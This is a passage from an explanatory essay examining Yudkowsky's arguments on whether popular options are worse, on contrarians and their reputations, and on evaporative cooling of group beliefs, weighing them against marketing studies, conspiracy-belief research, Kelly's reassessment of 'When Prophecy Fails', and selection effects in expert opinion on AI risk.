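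The reviews may have reflected popularity. On the scale that Tellis and colleagues gave their raters, the description of the top score begins with "A market leader". The researchers tested whether a brand's market share in one year helped predict its reviews in the next, and found that it didn't, although good reviews did help predict later market share. Rossi answered that prediction doesn't prove causation, since a weather forecast predicts rain without causing it. His objection is a fair warning about their claim that quality drives sales, but it matters less here because Yudkowsky's argument concerns only whether leaders are worse than their rivals, whatever the cause.

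Ratchford raised a different problem. The records contain only products that firms launched, and a firm that expects to lose to an established leader may never launch. The challengers in the data were therefore unusually strong, which makes it look easier than it is for a better product to overtake a popular one. This selection effect is much like Yudkowsky's, except that the weak rivals never reach the market. It should have made the leaders look worse relative to their challengers, but the best-reviewed product still usually took the lead.

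One reason may be that popular products can improve. In another of the comments, Jennifer Brown and John Morgan noted that a successful firm has money to invest in quality, and that Microsoft had used its profits to turn a weak first web browser into a good one. An option that takes the lead by luck may later become good enough to deserve it. Yudkowsky's argument treats quality as fixed, which is more reasonable for a keyboard layout than for a program updated every year or two.

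Software buyers in this period also replaced their programs about every three years, and Excel could read Lotus files, so they could switch from the leading program without losing their work. Both made it easier for the better product to win, and neither has much of a counterpart in a field where people learn one theory as students and keep it for life. Gretz and Basuroy (2013), in *Why Quality May Not Always Win*, made the same comparison using American video game sales from 1995 to 2007. They confirmed that quality and popularity both matter, but found that how much each matters varies over a product generation's life, so a result from one stage of a market may not hold at another.

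In their study of 19 markets, Tellis and colleagues also did not compare Windows PCs with Macs, the comparison that started Yudkowsky's argument, because they treated the two as separate markets. Ratchford suggested operating systems as a possible counterexample to their findings, because popularity effects should be strongest there. Windows and its predecessor DOS had dominated for more than 25 years without being demonstrably better than the Macintosh system or Linux. If Ratchford is right, Windows supports Yudkowsky's fallback claim but not the strong conclusion, since he did not claim that Windows was worse overall than both rivals.

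## Who takes up a contrarian idea first, and who stays

Yudkowsky's argument about popular options applies regardless of who chooses them. But people often judge an idea by its supporters. In another essay, "Contrarian Status Catch-22" (December 2009), he argued that this habit can turn people against a contrarian idea even when it is correct.

### How a strange idea gets a bad name

The essay grew out of a recorded conversation with Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, about the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which holds that every possible outcome of a measurement happens, each in its own branch of the universe. The more conventional view is that the possibilities "collapse" into a single outcome. Yudkowsky considers many-worlds obviously right. Aaronson told him he was less uncomfortable with the interpretation than with "the air of satisfaction that often comes with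 it". This sounded to Yudkowsky like an objection to the people who believed in many-worlds.

Yudkowsky explained the problem by imagining a new idea that is correct but sounds strange. The first people to support it in public will be those who care least about fitting in, who are rarely diplomatic. They talk as if the idea were almost certainly true, because it looks that way to them, while a cautious person would present it as a possibility worth considering. Listeners therefore find them arrogant. They are also likely to hold other unusual views, since the traits that let them defy opinion on one subject let them defy it on others. His examples were libertarianism, strident atheism and cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope that future medicine can revive them. The idea becomes associated with brash people who believe odd things, and many people stay away because supporting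 it would mean accepting that association as well as the idea's strangeness.

In Yudkowsky's account, an idea's awkward supporters are there from the start, and their reputation keeps out the more conventional people who would have made the idea look respectable. If the idea spreads anyway, its later supporters should be more conventional than its first ones. He did not claim that an idea's supporters get worse as it spreads.

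Robin Hanson, an economist who also wrote for Overcoming Bias, described that later stage in *Even When Contrarians Win, They Lose*. He compared a researcher who spends their early career on a contrarian view with one who sticks to standard views and so gains better contacts and publications. When the contrarian view becomes acceptable, the second researcher can move into the field, bring more prestige to it and get most of the credit. Hanson's evidence was a handful of cases he knew or had read about, including his own and that of Hugh Everett, who proposed the many-worlds interpretation. He concluded that a lack of supporters is weaker evidence against an idea than it seems, because people who want credit do better to wait.

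Yudkowsky supported his account by pointing to a double standard. He thought that people could argue confidently for collapse without anyone accusing them of smugness, and that atheists were more likely than priests to hear that nobody knows everything about the universe. If he was right, the complaint is about who may speak confidently and has little to do with how strong the evidence is. But this was only his impression, and he began by supposing that the idea was correct. A strange idea that is false would attract the same sort of people, so the character of an idea's first supporters is poor evidence against it and no evidence for it.

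Hanson objected in the comments that smug contrarians usually hold several contrarian beliefs, and that anyone who checked them all would probably find too few correct ones to justify the smugness. He suspected this was true even of very intelligent contrarians. Another commenter, Michael Vassar, replied that Hanson's suspicion was "simply wrong" about the smart contrarians of a century ago, if one counted only those whose arguments had stood up to criticism from other capable people. Vassar admitted his claim would need a lot of detailed support.

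Hanson and Vassar could both be right, because they were describing different groups. Suppose 10 of 100 strange ideas are true. A careless contrarian who accepts 3 of the true ideas and 18 of the false ones is right 14 per cent of the time, while a careful one who accepts 3 true ideas and 2 false ones is right 60 per cent of the time. If careless contrarians are much more common, contrarians' average accuracy will be as low as Hanson suspected. Vassar's test picks out the careful ones, but only people who can already tell good arguments from bad ones can apply it, and they could judge the ideas directly.

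### A poll to find the contrarians who are right

Yudkowsky proposed a statistical way to find the careful contrarians in *The Correct Contrarian Cluster*, a sequel he posted the same month. He guessed that some people have a general contrarian tendency. For example, someone who believes that explosives brought down the World Trade Center is probably more likely than average to believe in homeopathy. He allowed for exceptions, since someone with extreme left-wing views is unlikely to have extreme right-wing ones too. He also said his guess would be wrong if contrarian ideas turned out to form separate ideologies that did not correlate with one another.

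Yudkowsky expected a smaller group within this one to hold contrarian views because they investigate questions carefully. Two people might both believe in many-worlds, one after learning the physics and the other because they think it would be cool if Jesus were Batman in some world. He expected the person who learned the physics to be more likely than average to be an atheist, and the other to be more likely than average to believe in homeopathy.

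To separate them, Yudkowsky suggested asking 10,000 educated people about a long list of contrarian views. A few of the questions would be "slam-dunks", whose answers he thought were certain, and he would use these to judge who was reliable. Reliable people would be atheists, accept many-worlds and deny that there could be "p-zombies", imaginary beings physically identical to humans but without consciousness. He would then look at what these people thought about less certain questions. If they were much more likely than other contrarians to believe in cold fusion, he said, he would look into it more deeply.

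The method works only if the anchors are true. Some physicists reject many-worlds, and if they are right, the poll would exclude everyone who answered that question correctly and treat people who share a mistake as the most reliable contrarians. Yudkowsky knew about this danger. He also noted that his three anchors had more in common with one another than with a subject such as diet, so they might not pick out people who are right about diet. Adding anchors from other fields would help, but it would also make it more likely that one of them was wrong.

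One of Yudkowsky's own examples shows how the poll might go wrong. He had named Eric Falkenstein, who writes about risk and return in finance, as a contrarian with the kind of case that made him pay attention. A commenter later pointed out that Falkenstein wrote in 2016 that he had converted to Christianity and did not believe in evolution by natural selection. If Falkenstein was right about finance, the poll would have missed him.

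Shared influences could also make the poll misleading. One commenter imagined a crowd who all follow a single writer, and so are right about the three things he gets right and wrong about the two he gets wrong. Their answers would correlate but amount to one person's opinion.

Another commenter suggested using predictions about the coming year as anchors, because they could be checked against events. Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project later collected such evidence by asking a few thousand volunteers to estimate the chances of international events. A small group did better than the rest more consistently than luck would explain, so accuracy can be a lasting trait, at least within one subject. Yudkowsky's method works only if accuracy also carries over between subjects, so that someone who is right about physics is more likely to be right about diet. The project's results on international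 affairs don't show whether it does.

### The appeal of a minority opinion

Yudkowsky said he couldn't cite an experiment to support his guess about a general contrarian tendency. Some of the best evidence for it comes from research on conspiracy theories. *Measuring Individual Differences in Generic Beliefs in Conspiracy Theories Across Cultures* describes a questionnaire about conspiracies in general, and people's answers predicted fairly well which specific theories they would believe.

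Imhoff and Lamberty (2017), in *Too special to be duped*, tested whether a wish to be different from other people helps to explain belief in conspiracy theories. Oxenham (2017), in *Believing widely doubted conspiracy theories satisfies some people's need to feel special*, describes their three studies. In the first, 238 Americans said how important being distinctive was to them and whether they believed each of 99 conspiracy theories. People who believed one theory were more likely to believe others, and those who most wanted to be distinctive tended to believe more. A second study of 465 people found the same link. The abstract of *Too special to be duped* calls the link between wanting to be distinctive and believing conspiracy theories "modest but robust".

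For their third study, Imhoff and Lamberty made up a theory that smoke detectors give off a dangerous sound. They told half of 290 participants that 81 per cent of Germans believed it and the other half that 81 per cent doubted it. On average this made no difference to belief in the theory, but participants prone to conspiracy theories believed it more strongly when told that most Germans doubted it. A quarter of all participants still believed it after the researchers admitted inventing it. In an article for the website Knowing Neurons, the researchers described the effects as relatively small but consistent. Separately, Lantian, Muller and colleagues found in *"I know things they don't know!"* (2017) that people who believe conspiracy theories tend to feel that they have information few others have.

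These studies support part of Yudkowsky's guess, that contrarian beliefs go together. But conspiracy theories resemble one another, and anyone who distrusts governments and companies has a reason to believe several of them. A fairer test would be to ask the same people about unrelated subjects, such as diet and quantum mechanics. The studies also can't show whether some contrarians are right more often than others. The smoke-detector theory, for example, was deliberately false. Researchers would need to include unpopular theories that later proved true and see who had picked them out.

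The third study also suggests a motive Yudkowsky left out. The first supporters he describes believe a strange idea because it seems true to them, and they don't much mind that others disagree. Some of Imhoff and Lamberty's participants found the idea more believable because others disagreed. Support from people like these is weaker evidence that an idea is good. It also weakens the survival argument a little, since an option may keep some of its users because few people use it.

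### When the moderates leave

Yudkowsky had already written about the people who leave a group, in *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (December 2007). He wanted to explain why cults often seemed to become more fanatical after a shock, such as a failed prophecy or a scandal about the founder. The usual explanation was that the members themselves became more fanatical because of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when the facts conflict with what they believe or have done. Someone who has given away their property because they believe the world is about to end can hardly bear to admit the mistake, so they look for reasons to believe even more firmly.

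Yudkowsky suggested that a group can change even if its members don't. He took the idea from a method of cooling a cloud of trapped atoms by letting the fastest ones escape. These atoms have more energy than average, so the average energy of the rest falls. In a cult, the most sceptical members are likely to leave first, so the average conviction of the rest rises.

Suppose that four members of a group rate their trust in its leader at 90, 80, 60 and 30 out of 100, an average of 65. After a prophecy fails, each rating drops by 10 points, and the most sceptical member, now at 20, leaves. The other three are at 80, 70 and 50, an average of about 67. The group's average trust has risen, even though every member trusts the leader less than before.

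The departure also leaves the member at 50, who used to be a moderate, as the chief doubter, with two believers to argue against. If the believers persuade this member to move to 70, the group's average rises to 73, and if they drive the member out, it rises to 75. Yudkowsky concluded that a group should keep its dissenters longer than seems justified, because each time one leaves, someone else becomes the odd one out. He made an exception for technical work, where people may get nothing done unless they can exclude those who don't know the subject.

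His clearest example was a mailing list for transhumanists, who want to use technology to improve human abilities. A few left-wing members insulted the libertarians until most of them left and most of the rest stopped posting. The remaining group was well to the left of the original. He also cited the followers of the novelist Ayn Rand, many of whom left after learning of her affair with her associate Nathaniel Branden. Yudkowsky wrote that the Ayn Rand Institute was reportedly more fanatical than the original circle. That comparison is weak, because Rand broke with Branden in 1968 and her followers founded the institute only in 1985, after her death.

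Neither example shows how much of the change came from people leaving and how much from people changing their minds. Finding out would require questioning the same members before and after a shock. If cognitive dissonance plays a role, those who stay should be more convinced than they were before. Evaporative cooling requires only that they were more convinced than those who left.

### What remains of "When Prophecy Fails"

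Yudkowsky's main example came from "When Prophecy Fails", a 1956 book by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, had predicted that a great flood would strike North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers first. The psychologists and several paid observers joined her group, posing as believers. They reported that when no saucer came, the committed members kept their faith and began eagerly seeking converts. Yudkowsky noticed that one member had walked out as soon as the saucer failed to land, and asked whether that person was likely to have been an average member or a relatively sceptical one.

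In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Kelly (2025) used Festinger's newly unsealed papers to challenge the book. The researchers' notes show that the group was seeking converts before the prophecy failed. Martin's most important followers, Charles and Lillian Laughead, had already sent out her messages and announced a book of her teachings. The group broke up after the failure. In 1955 Martin told the editor of a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically. None of the 24 volumes of her later teachings defends the prediction.

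Kelly also found that the researchers had helped create the fervour they described. Martin called Riecken "Brother Henry" and believed he had a special spiritual status. On the night the prophecy failed, Riecken mocked her first explanation and left the house. He then came back and announced that his doubts had gone. Martin cheered up and wrote in a new message that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood.

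The remaining evidence for Yudkowsky concerns who left. According to the book, 33 people attended meetings in East Lansing, Michigan, of whom eight were heavily committed, seven were somewhat doubtful and 18 could hardly be called members. Several followers left before the final deadline. One, whom the book calls Manya, went for a drink with her boyfriend after an early disappointment and never returned. This fits his guess that the less committed leave first. But he also needed a group that lasted and became more extreme, and Martin's did not last.

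Kelly has stronger evidence about recruiting than about belief. He counts only continued faith in this particular prophecy, and by that standard the belief died quickly. But Martin and the Laugheads still believed in messages from aliens, and in May 1955 the Laugheads waited for another saucer on the word of a different psychic. They had held such beliefs before they met Martin, so this isn't evidence that her failed prophecy made them more fanatical. Festinger and his colleagues blamed the group's break-up on legal troubles. Martin had fled because she feared being sent to a mental hospital, and the Laugheads were fighting to keep their children. So the break-up alone doesn't prove that everyone had stopped believing.

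Yudkowsky's premise that cults often come back stronger after a failed prophecy is doubtful too. He mentioned the Jehovah's Witnesses, who had expected Armageddon in 1975, but Kelly cites two studies which found that failed prophecies reduced the Witnesses' efforts to win converts. This doesn't rule out evaporative cooling, because a smaller and more fanatical group might also recruit less. Kelly also cites a study of a Baha'i group whose size, conviction and enthusiasm all declined after a failed prediction, and the drop in conviction is harder to reconcile with evaporative cooling.

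Kelly argued in another article that scholars had overestimated how often such groups survive, because surviving groups are easier to find than defunct ones. He re-examined five groups that one influential review had counted as survivors and found that two had disintegrated immediately and a third had lost many members. Evaporative cooling may still happen in groups that survive, and the mailing list is a plausible case. But failed prophecies are weak evidence for it.

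### AI risk as a minority view

The people who best know the arguments for an unpopular view are often those already persuaded by them, so it is hard to say whose opinion should count. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, faced this problem in *Is my view contrarian?* (2014). He believed the long-term effects of artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) would most likely be extremely bad, and a survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers suggested his view was somewhat out of line with theirs. He doubted that they were the right experts, because most of them had thought little about long-term effects. But the people who had studied those effects had no special record of accurate predictions, and they had chosen the subject partly because of what they already believed. The economist Philip Trammell has shown how such selection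 can mislead, using the case for AI safety research as one of his examples. Suppose the case for a claim takes four rounds of argument, each round convinces 60 per cent of its listeners, and the rest stop listening. Of 1,000 people, 216 hear the last round and about 130 accept the claim. Most people who have heard the whole case therefore accept it, although 87 per cent of those who began listening do not. This could happen whether the claim was true or false, so agreement among specialists in AI risk is weaker evidence than it looks. The wider field of AI researchers isn't necessarily right either, since many of them may never have heard the later arguments.
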